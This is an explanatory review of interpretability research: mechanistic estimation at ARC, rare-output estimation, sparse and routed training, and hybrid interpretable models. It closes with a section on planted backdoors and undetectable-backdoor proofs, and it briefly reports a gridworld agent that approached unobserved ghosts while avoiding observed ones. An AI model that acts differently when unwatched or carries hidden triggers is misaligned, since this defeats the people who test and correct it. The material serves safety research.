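Nobody has proved that the digits of π are evenly distributed, but we can still guess that one tenth of them are zeros by treating the digits as random. ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way, by assuming they have no structure beyond what someone has found, making a best guess on that basis, and revising it when someone finds more structure.

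In the first section's example of the two curve detectors, ARC's method assumes that nothing else in the network cancels the early detector's signal until someone finds something that does. ARC tried the method on a transformer that finds the largest of four numbers, one of the models from the compact proofs study. ARC roughly followed the reasoning of the cubic proof but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them. The estimates were much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved lower bounds were.

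ARC now calls the result a mechanistic estimate, meaning one deduced from a model's weights and structure instead of from sampled runs. ARC researcher Mike Winer admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic". The working rule is never to assume that a network treats unchecked inputs the same way as checked ones.

For example, suppose a network has 1,000 possible inputs, and its known structure suggests that it answers "yes" to half of them. An analyst checks 100 at random, and the answer is "yes" every time. Ordinary sampling would put the share of "yes" answers at about 100%. For a mechanistic estimate, the analyst counts the 100 known answers but still assumes "yes" for only half of the other 900, which gives 550, or 55%. If the network always answers "yes", its weights should contain a reason, and the estimate for the unchecked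 inputs rises only when someone finds that reason.

This is a strange way to treat such strong evidence. ARC justifies it by arguing that training may have produced a network that behaves differently on inputs nobody has tried, and that sampling can't detect this.

### How much does an explanation explain?

ARC measures the quality of an explanation with surprise accounting. The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The total is the surprise of the explanation itself, which counts everything that had to turn out a certain way for it to work, plus the surprise that remains once we accept the explanation.

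ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs TRUE. The inputs have 256 possible combinations, so without an explanation the surprise is 256 bits.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true for three quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
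| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers, so one of those answers must be true. This explanation is a proof, but the second and third still remove more than half of the surprise without being proofs.

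ARC says an analyst fully understands a model when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. At that point there is no reason to expect a better explanation. This standard also answers the lookup table problem from the section on unexplained computation. A table of memorised answers is a poor explanation if a shorter one exists, but it is good enough if the network has only memorised the answers.

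### The matching sampling principle

In practice, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) mostly uses the simpler test of whether a mechanistic estimate is more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimation method that is, on average, at least as accurate as running the network on N random inputs and takes about as much computation. The method receives the network's weights and an explanation of their structure that can be about as long as the weights.

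An explanation could simply contain the answer. To prevent this, the full version of the conjecture requires the method to do well on average over many different questions about the same network.

ARC expects that a method that never does worse than sampling would do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose a harmful output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. An analyst who knows this can estimate each probability from a few million samples and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸, whereas sampling the harmful output directly would take around 10¹⁸ runs.

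ARC wants one algorithm to build these explanations during training and another to use them, and doesn't expect people to be able to read them. If that worked, the algorithms could give a good estimate of the effects of part of a network even if there were no explanation of that part that a person could follow.

### A network with ten parameters

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has most closely studied a family of recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read the sequence one number at a time and update the same neurons after each number.

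The smallest that ARC describes has two neurons and ten parameters, and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁. It only has to say which is smaller, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 times. ARC derived that error rate from the weights:

1. The network uses ReLU and has no constant terms, so the plane of possible inputs divides into wedges that meet at the origin. In each wedge, the difference between the two logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive.
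2. In four of the six wedges, comparing a₀ with a₁ is enough to show that the answer is always right.
3. The other two wedges contain the line where x₀ equals x₁. There, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network switches its answer very slightly to one side of the line.
4. The inputs that it gets wrong lie in two thin slivers, whose angles add up to about 1/2,048 of a radian. The inputs are normally distributed and independent, so every direction is equally likely, and a full circle is 2π radians. The error rate is therefore about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000.

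Estimating this rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the second step, and 22 for the two near-equalities in the third. ARC considers this a full understanding, because training probably had to make the two coefficients nearly equal.

Checking each wedge separately would not work for a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a 32-parameter network with 98.5% accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. This roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands the network.

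### A network with 432 parameters

The next network that ARC studied in depth has 16 neurons and 432 parameters. It reads ten numbers and finds the second-largest 95.3% of the time. ARC could read five of its neurons, starting with neurons 2 and 4. In simplified form, they update after each new number x as follows:

new h₂ = ReLU(h₂ + h₄)

new h₄ = ReLU(x − h₂ − h₄)

The sum h₂ + h₄ is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 stores the previous maximum, and neuron 4 stores how much the new number exceeds it by. For example, if the network reads 0.3, 1.2 and 0.8, neuron 2 takes the values 0, 0.3 and 1.2, and neuron 4 takes the values 0.3, 0.9 and 0. Three more neurons build on these two.

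| Neuron | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one |
| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds all earlier ones, or 0 |
| 7 | The largest number so far, minus the latest |
| 6 | The same as neuron 7, but ignoring the second-latest number |
| 1 | The same as neuron 7, but ignoring the third-latest number |

Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. This network was 99% accurate, but it needs 22 neurons, so the trained network, which has only 16, can't be a copy of it.

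Most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, so ARC couldn't pick out small groups and interpret them in the same way. It also couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handmade network. The five descriptions are approximations, and their errors grow as the neurons become more complex. ARC did not work out how those errors affect the answer.

The five readable neurons take almost no input from the other 11, so the unexplained part has little effect on what the explained part computes. This is close to the isolation condition in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. But the network calculates its ten logits from all 16 neurons, so an analyst can't tell from five of them how often the answer is right. ARC therefore didn't get an adequate estimate of the accuracy from the partial explanation, although running the network a few thousand times is enough to measure it.

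ARC challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic estimate for this network that is as efficient as sampling. In the online discussion, one reader found a formula that closely fits the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest one arrived. Martin Keane found that the network became 100% accurate when all the inputs except the two largest were set to zero, which suggests that its errors come from interference by the other eight. Removing almost any neuron reduced the accuracy. These findings describe the network better, but they come from running it, and nobody in the discussion used them to deduce an estimate of its accuracy from the weights. In mid-November 2026, ARC's blog still listed no solution.

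This network shows that isolating a readable part of even a very small network may do little to help predict its behaviour. It is only one example, though, and a less dense network might be easier.

### Rare outputs of language models

Estimates would be most useful for events too rare to sample. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested four methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top prediction. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and prompts whose tokens were drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as Python code or Spanish text.

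Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts per distribution to find the true probabilities. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which looks for prompts that produce the token and then gives them less weight to correct for oversampling them. Suppose the token appears only after a trigger word found in one prompt in a million. If the analyst puts the trigger word in half of the prompts, half of the runs produce the token. Each of those runs counts as only 0.000002 of a run, because the trigger word is 500,000 times as common as it normally is. The average over all runs is one in a million, the correct probability.

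The other two methods extrapolated from activations. Quadratic logit decomposition, or QLD, recorded the model's final activation on n ordinary prompts and split each activation into two parts that were uncorrelated across the prompts. It then treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, which gave n² artificial activations, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 runs. The simplest method fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit.

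Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD on average. The normal distribution was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because a search for an input that produces a given output can fail completely. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. But the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

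Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found problems with both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable prompt and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton didn't detect this in their scoring because they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an analyst wouldn't normally know. QLD tended to overestimate the probabilities of rare events. Its two parts are uncorrelated but can still depend on each other.

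Their own method divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, six steps that each have a one-in-ten probability give a total probability of one in a million. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the method beat the strongest earlier method in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD could do better because it tended to overestimate. This tendency suits a safety test, but a method that usually overestimates can still underestimate a particular risk.

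These experiments covered only single tokens after random prompts. The harmful behaviour developers worry about usually involves long outputs or a series of actions.

### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's strongest result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of multi-layer perceptrons with random weights and normally distributed inputs, without running the networks.

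Their method tracks the distribution of activations from layer to layer. For example, if a neuron's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its ReLU output averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. An output that weights one such neuron by 3 and another by −1 therefore averages about 0.80.

This is exact for one hidden layer. In deeper networks, the neurons' inputs are only approximately normal, so the method also tracks quantities called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure how far the distribution is from normal. Tracking more orders takes more computation but gives a better estimate if the network is wide enough.

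Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and a certain class of activation functions, their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy, by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms were often slower than sampling because ARC has not optimised them for hardware.

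The advantage was larger for rare events. In one test, the new method estimated the probability that a neuron's input would exceed 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about one in 5,700. The new method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that.

These results show that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling for networks with random weights, where the noise assumption holds by design. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC explains that training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the current algorithm would leave them out. ARC hopes to identify these cumulants during training and update the list of them after each step, but expects this to be much harder.

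ARC has also opened a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). According to a participant's post, *predicting a network without running*, the first prize round uses networks with 32 layers, so it tests deep networks, where the published method is weakest.

### What if the noise has a pattern?

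The main objection to this approach is that an estimate can be badly wrong if the analyst has missed some structure. In the example with three conditions, the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ depends on the conditions being independent. If a single unusual phrase causes all three, the true probability could be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. An attempted proof would have failed here, which would at least have warned the analyst.

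Winer accepts that default assumptions can give terrible estimates. ARC's reply is the no-coincidence principle, the idea that when a network behaves very differently from what its known structure predicts, there must be a structural reason. An analyst can then add that reason to the explanation and correct the estimate. The reason might be too hard to find in the finished weights, so ARC wants to record structure as training creates it.

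Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, separates the two bets behind this reply in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

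The second bet matters more for an unexplained part, because an explanation can't correct an estimate until someone finds it. Winer says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. Similarly, ARC knows that the 11 unexplained neurons in the 432-parameter network have structure, but still can't use it.

Surprise accounting can sometimes show that an explanation is missing structure. If a network is right 95% of the time and the explanation predicts 60% accuracy, the analyst has more to find. But a harmful behaviour that occurs on one input in a billion has almost no effect on measured accuracy, so the explanation could account for nearly all the surprise and still omit that behaviour.

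### Estimating what a proof can't bound

In the first section's worked example, the proof failed when the unexplained part could add a vector of length 1.6. If that vector's direction were random in 768 dimensions, the chance that it would reverse the decision would be less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. Under the noise assumption, the decision would therefore be almost certain to hold even though the proof failed.

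The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the analyst has searched for structure in the network. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a network with three neurons that would cause a bad output if all three fired at once. An analyst could see this in the weights without knowing any input that activates all three. If each neuron fires independently on one prompt in a thousand, this discovery raises the estimate from practically zero to one in a billion. Neither a random sample of a million prompts nor a proved limit of 1.6 would have given that figure.

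Whether a one-in-a-billion chance of failure is acceptable depends on how people use the model. Over a billion independent prompts, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%. Real prompts may also differ from those in the declared domain. If no prompt is more than 1,000 times as common in use as the analyst assumed, the chance of failure per prompt is at most one in a million. But an attacker who finds a prompt that causes a failure can use it every time, so an estimate can't replace a proof when the guarantee has to hold against someone who chooses the input.

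An estimate could still help developers make the failure rarer. If the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, they can train the model to lower it. With importance sampling, this means finding harmful prompts and training on them, which developers already do. A mechanistic estimate could let them reduce the risk without finding such a prompt. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested training with mechanistic estimates by teaching a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because their estimates are reliable only for random weights and so become less reliable as the network learns.

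## Can training keep the opaque part small and in a known place?

Ordinary training rewards accurate predictions regardless of where in the network the computation happens. Developers can change the training so that less of the network is opaque, or so that the opaque part is where they want it. Small examples include the penalty on connections between clusters that Filan and colleagues tried in 2021, Ladner and Althoff's verification-aware training, and Somani's program heads. Other researchers have redesigned much more of the network or its training.

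### Setting most weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every dimension of the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code with most of these connections missing. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until the sparsest models had only about one in 1,000 left.

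They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still perform it when every other unit was fixed at its average value. The units were neurons and single dimensions of the residual stream or of an attention head. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with a similar prediction error. Removing only a circuit's units severely damaged performance on its task.

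In the quotation circuit, one neuron in an early MLP detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The rest of the network can therefore interfere directly through at most the other 32. By comparison, a single MLP neuron in GPT-2 small has 1,536 connections. A proof would also have to cover whatever else writes to the residual channels the circuit reads. Gao and colleagues did not attempt such a proof, and they acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

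Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Longer lists dilute the average, so two open brackets among 40 tokens give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one among ten. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The explanation thus predicted failures on inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

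This circuit is less isolated than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the smaller contributors that Gao and colleagues left out of their description have another 1,217.

The main disadvantage of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its ability and its interpretability, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

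They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two models' activations to correspond through "bridges", which translate between them before every attention and MLP layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The bridged sparse model is another stand-in, so a proof about the ordinary model would still need a limit on how much the two can differ.

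*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further by trying to explain single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones. The weights set to zero need no explanation. This is good evidence that sparsity makes the opaque part smaller. But sparse training doesn't gather the remaining opaque weights in one place. Gao and colleagues found that some concepts were still spread over several units that also did other work, especially in more complex tasks.

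### Penalising connections between modules

Training can also encourage a network to form separate groups of neurons. Rearranging the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what an ordinary network computes or how training scores it, so nothing encourages related neurons to be near each other. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) changes this by giving each neuron a position in space and penalising long connections more than short ones. It also swaps neurons' positions during training when this would shorten their connections. The aim is to make modules visible in a diagram of the network.

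Golechha and colleagues (2025) trained networks to form clusters that don't interact. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training produced smaller circuits but did not make the clusters more specialised by task. That fits Béna and Goodman's finding that even strongly separated sub-networks may not specialise. Smaller circuits give an analyst less to explain for each task, but the analyst may still have to examine every cluster if the clusters don't specialise.

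### Sending chosen knowledge to chosen neurons

Gradient routing gives developers more direct control by letting them choose which parts of the network learn from which data. During training, backpropagation works backwards from the error to calculate a gradient, which shows how each weight should change to reduce the error. Gradient routing blocks parts of the gradient, depending on the training example.

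Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. They replace a neuron's activation, a, with

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The result always equals a, so the network's output doesn't change. If m is 1, the neuron learns from the example as usual. If m is 0, no gradient flows back through the neuron, so the weights that produce its activation don't learn from the example by that route.

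Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters to store what it learned from the token "California" in a single dimension of the residual stream, across 13 layers. The output tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed any of these. They call this effect absorption. Once a region has learned something useful from the routed examples, it also helps with similar examples, so the rest of the network has less error to correct and learns less about them.

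Absorption is routing's main advantage over data filtering, which leaves unwanted examples out of the training data. Filtering fails when developers miss some of the unwanted examples, but routing can still draw much of what the model learns from the missed examples into the chosen region, which developers can then delete.

Cloud and colleagues tested this in a model with 0.7 billion parameters by routing 20 tokens related to virology, such as "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the neurons had also become important for general language. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on web text and tried to restore its knowledge of biology with two examples. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on the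 biology texts, but only 0.03 higher on web text.

They also used routing to separate two behaviours. They trained an agent to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a small grid. The training process had information about which square the agent reached in only some episodes, and the agent could detect which squares were under observation. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid observed ghosts but go to nearby unobserved ones. With routing, one module learned to reach diamonds and another to reach ghosts, so the researchers could use the diamond module alone. With 5% observation, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much observation.

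### How much leaks into the rest of the model?

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method and measured how much of the unwanted knowledge ended up outside the chosen region. Their version treats three kinds of training text differently.

| Training text | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted topic | The whole model | Only the chosen region |
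| Labelled as other topics | Everything except the chosen region | Everything except the chosen region |
| Unlabelled | The whole model | The whole model |

Disabling the region on some ordinary text during training teaches the rest of the model to work without it, which should reduce the kind of damage that deletion caused in the earlier experiment.

They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. The chosen region had one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. In one test, they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After they deleted the region, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

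965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

With filtering, leakage would be 1, because the model would learn normally from every Spanish example the filter missed. Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters.

These figures are low, but they measure average prediction error, so they can't show whether a particular fact leaked. The equivalent of 965,000 tokens is still a lot of text, and a dangerous set of instructions could be much shorter.

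In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, this model performed worse on biology than models trained on filtered data. The researchers then trained each model on biology to see how quickly it would catch up with an unfiltered model. The routed model took 350 steps, as did a model trained without biology or related subjects. A model whose biology knowledge had been removed after training by a conventional unlearning method took 50 steps. The penalty for routing was equivalent to about 5% or 6% of the training computation.

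Roland and colleagues extended routing to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They add a small module for each restricted topic beside the main MLP in every layer, so the layer's output is

MLP(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …

where h is the layer's input, each E is a module, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The modules in their 800-million-parameter model covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With accurate labels, switching off a module had about the same effect as leaving its topic out of the training data. Training took no more computation than for an ordinary model, and the extra modules were small. One model could also offer any combination of the four topics, which would otherwise require training a separate model for each combination.

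When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, the routed model predicted text on the removed topics as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data matched the ordinary model at 85%. The routed model's figure is still far from zero, partly because general language skills help with every topic. In their experiments with children's stories, a model that had never seen one category of story still reached 65% on it. The researchers also let the main part of the 800-million-parameter model learn from half of the batches on restricted topics, because complete separation made the modules less capable.

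Switching a module off guarantees that it can't affect the output, because its contribution is multiplied by zero. This guarantee doesn't cover knowledge that leaked into the rest of the model, and nothing limits what the module can do when it is on.

Routing also depends on labels, and developers can label text about virology but not the text that will teach a model computations nobody can explain. Routing can therefore put a chosen topic in a known place, but opaque computation remains in both the modules and the main part of the model. Cloud and colleagues argue that developers may not need to understand a model completely if they can control a limited set of safety-critical properties, such as hazardous knowledge. If so, the important boundary would be between dangerous and harmless abilities rather than between explained and unexplained computation. But some dangerous abilities overlap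 with useful ones, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

### Readable rules with an opaque fallback

Hybrid models, like those in the first section, specify the opaque part's role from the start. *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy* (Frost, Lipton and colleagues, 2024) combines a short list of readable rules with an opaque neural network. Its example classifies growths in mammograms as benign or malignant. The first rule is that a round growth with a sharply defined margin is benign. Three such rules cover 63% of the test cases, and the whole model is 79% accurate, within one percentage point of the network alone.

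Their algorithm builds the list one rule at a time. At each step, it considers only rules that apply to enough of the remaining cases, and picks the one with the lowest share of mistakes. It stops when the list covers enough cases. Frost and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, there is a limit to how much worse this list can be than the best possible one. If the best list has k rules, covers a share c of the training cases and is wrong on a share b of those, the algorithm's list has at most 4k rules, covers at least c/2 and is wrong on at most 4b. For example, if the best list has three rules, covers 60% of cases and is wrong on 5% of those, the algorithm's list has at most 12 rules, covers at least 30% and is wrong on at most 20% of those. This guarantee is weak in practice, though the actual list may be much better.

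Brassart and Simon, in *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, use small networks instead of rules. All the networks answer a yes-or-no question with 1 or 0, and the final answer is the largest output:

y = max(x₁, x₂, …, x_n, x_large)

If any small network outputs 1, the answer is "yes", whatever the large network does. Brassart and Simon convert the small networks into binary decision diagrams, a form of logical circuit that a program can check efficiently. They could then prove, for example, that a person's gender never affects a small network's decision. On some standard datasets, the small networks made over 94% of the decisions that the method covers.

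The networks to be converted have to be very small. Converting one with ten hidden neurons took 0.02 seconds with five inputs and about 45 minutes with 25. The method also covers only "yes" answers, because a "no" requires the large network to output 0 as well, and the large network can't correct a small network's false "yes". In one of the better configurations on a diabetes dataset, the small networks had a false-positive rate of 27%. Penalising these errors more heavily reduces them, but the small networks then cover fewer cases.

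### Language models with a residual path

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have labelled, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then uses only those concepts to answer. If the labels leave out something important, the model becomes less accurate, so developers often add a residual path that carries other useful information. The readable concepts and the opaque residual path then both contribute to every answer.

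*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna, 2026) describes how this path can undermine the concepts. If a user corrects the wing colour from red to blue, the residual may still encode red wings. The paper's model learns how the concepts and the residual vary together, then updates the residual whenever someone corrects a concept. For example, if a concept and a residual variable each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, raising the concept by 1 raises the expected residual by 0.8. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes training the unlabelled path to contain no information about the labelled concepts. Neither method limits how much the residual can change the answer.

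The largest language model of this kind in the recent literature is Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked tokens. Just before the output, it splits its final activation vector, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for labelled concepts, u is a similar sum for concepts learned without labels, and ε is the residual. The labels come from a library of over 33,000 concepts. Each token's logit is then the sum of the contributions from these three parts, as in the first section's split.

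The split is always possible because the residual, ε, is whatever k and u leave over, so what matters is how small training makes it. Madsen and colleagues trained the unlabelled concepts to reproduce whatever the labelled ones missed, and randomly switched off the residual during training so that the model would rely on it less. After training, the concepts supplied on average 87.6% of the total size of the three contributions to the logits, and the residual supplied 12.4%. But the 87.6% includes the unlabelled concepts, so the labelled concepts' share must be smaller. Training may have moved much of the opaque computation from the residual into the unlabelled concepts.

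The loss in ability was moderate. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. The concept layer accounts for about 4% of the model's parameters.

That small share also shows how little the concept layer explains. An ordinary transformer still computes h, so it determines which concepts are active. Madsen and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't make every neuron or attention head understandable. The design also doesn't meet the isolation condition in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, because training adjusts the same transformer to produce both the concepts and the residual. Barbiero and colleagues built their own language models from that theory and report that these models perform as well as equivalent opaque ones.

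### Which kind of split supports a bound?

Frost and colleagues split the task by input, so the analyst doesn't need to limit what the opaque network might do on cases the rules cover. Suppose the rules in the mammogram example, which cover 63% of cases, are right on 85% of those. The whole model is right on at least 0.63 × 0.85, or about 54%, of all cases, even if the network is wrong on all the others. Brassart and Simon's design gives a one-sided version of this bound, because the large network can turn a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse.

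Steerling-8B splits the computation by component, so the readable part contributes to every case but never decides one alone. This requires a limit on the opaque part, and a small average share doesn't provide it. Suppose two tokens have these contributions:

| Token | Concepts | Residual | Logit | Share from concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | −1.0 | 6.0 | 87.5% |
| B | 6.3 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 87.5% |

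The concepts favour A by 0.7, but the model chooses B because the residual favours B by 1.9.

A developer could detect such cases while the model runs by checking whether the concepts alone would give the same answer. The program could accept the answer if the two match and otherwise refuse or ask a person. This would separate inputs, rather than components, by whether the answer depends on the residual. The share of accepted answers would then matter more than the average size of the residual.

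Alternatively, the developer could cap the length of ε with an output limiter, like the one in the section on combining guarantees. The concepts would then decide the answer whenever their lead exceeded the largest shift the cap allowed. The cap is easier to use here than in the middle of a transformer, because the model adds ε only after computing k and u, so ε can't change them for the same prediction. It could still affect later predictions by changing a token that the model then reads. Since an opaque transformer chooses the active concepts, the cap wouldn't guarantee that they were the right ones for the text.

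## Could harmful behaviour hide in the unexplained part?

A part of a network can have almost no effect on average and still cause serious harm. Suppose an unexplained part changes only one answer in a million, from harmless to dangerous. The part can't change the model's accuracy by more than 0.0001 percentage points. A test with 10,000 random prompts has only a 1% chance of including one that the part affects. But if the model answers a billion prompts a day, the part will make about 1,000 of those answers dangerous.

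Average scores for interpretability tools are just as uninformative. If a stand-in omits the part and its loss rises by 20 on one token in a million, its average loss rises by only 0.00002. Removing Δ, the small leftover in Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition, had an effect 500 times as large. Rare behaviour may even be especially likely to end up in the remainder, because capturing it would barely reduce the average error that a stand-in is trained to minimise.

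A proved limit on the unexplained part's influence would answer this objection, because it would hold for every input in the declared domain, however rare. But researchers have not proved a useful limit of this kind for a whole language model, so the assumption that this part is harmless rests on tests and averages.

### Behaviour that an adversary plants

The problem is hardest when someone hides the harmful behaviour deliberately, for example with a backdoor. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on inputs with a secret property, called the trigger, and normally on almost all other inputs.

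*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. The paper proves two results about whether the bank could detect this.

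The first assumes that the bank can only run the model, and that nobody can feasibly forge a digital signature. Any model then has a backdoored version that the bank can't expose, because finding even one input on which it differs from the original would take too much computation.

The second result is that no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even if the bank has the weights and the training data. It covers only two methods for training simple models with one layer of random features. It also assumes that the company controls the random numbers used in training and that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

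Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a roadblock to certifying robustness. Suppose a training method always produced models whose decisions never changed when the input changed slightly, and someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in such a model. A sound verifier would never certify the backdoored model, because that model isn't robust. If an efficient sound verifier did certify the honestly trained models, it could be used to detect the backdoor, which contradicts the assumption that the backdoor is undetectable. The verifier must therefore almost always fail to certify the honestly trained models too, even though they are robust.

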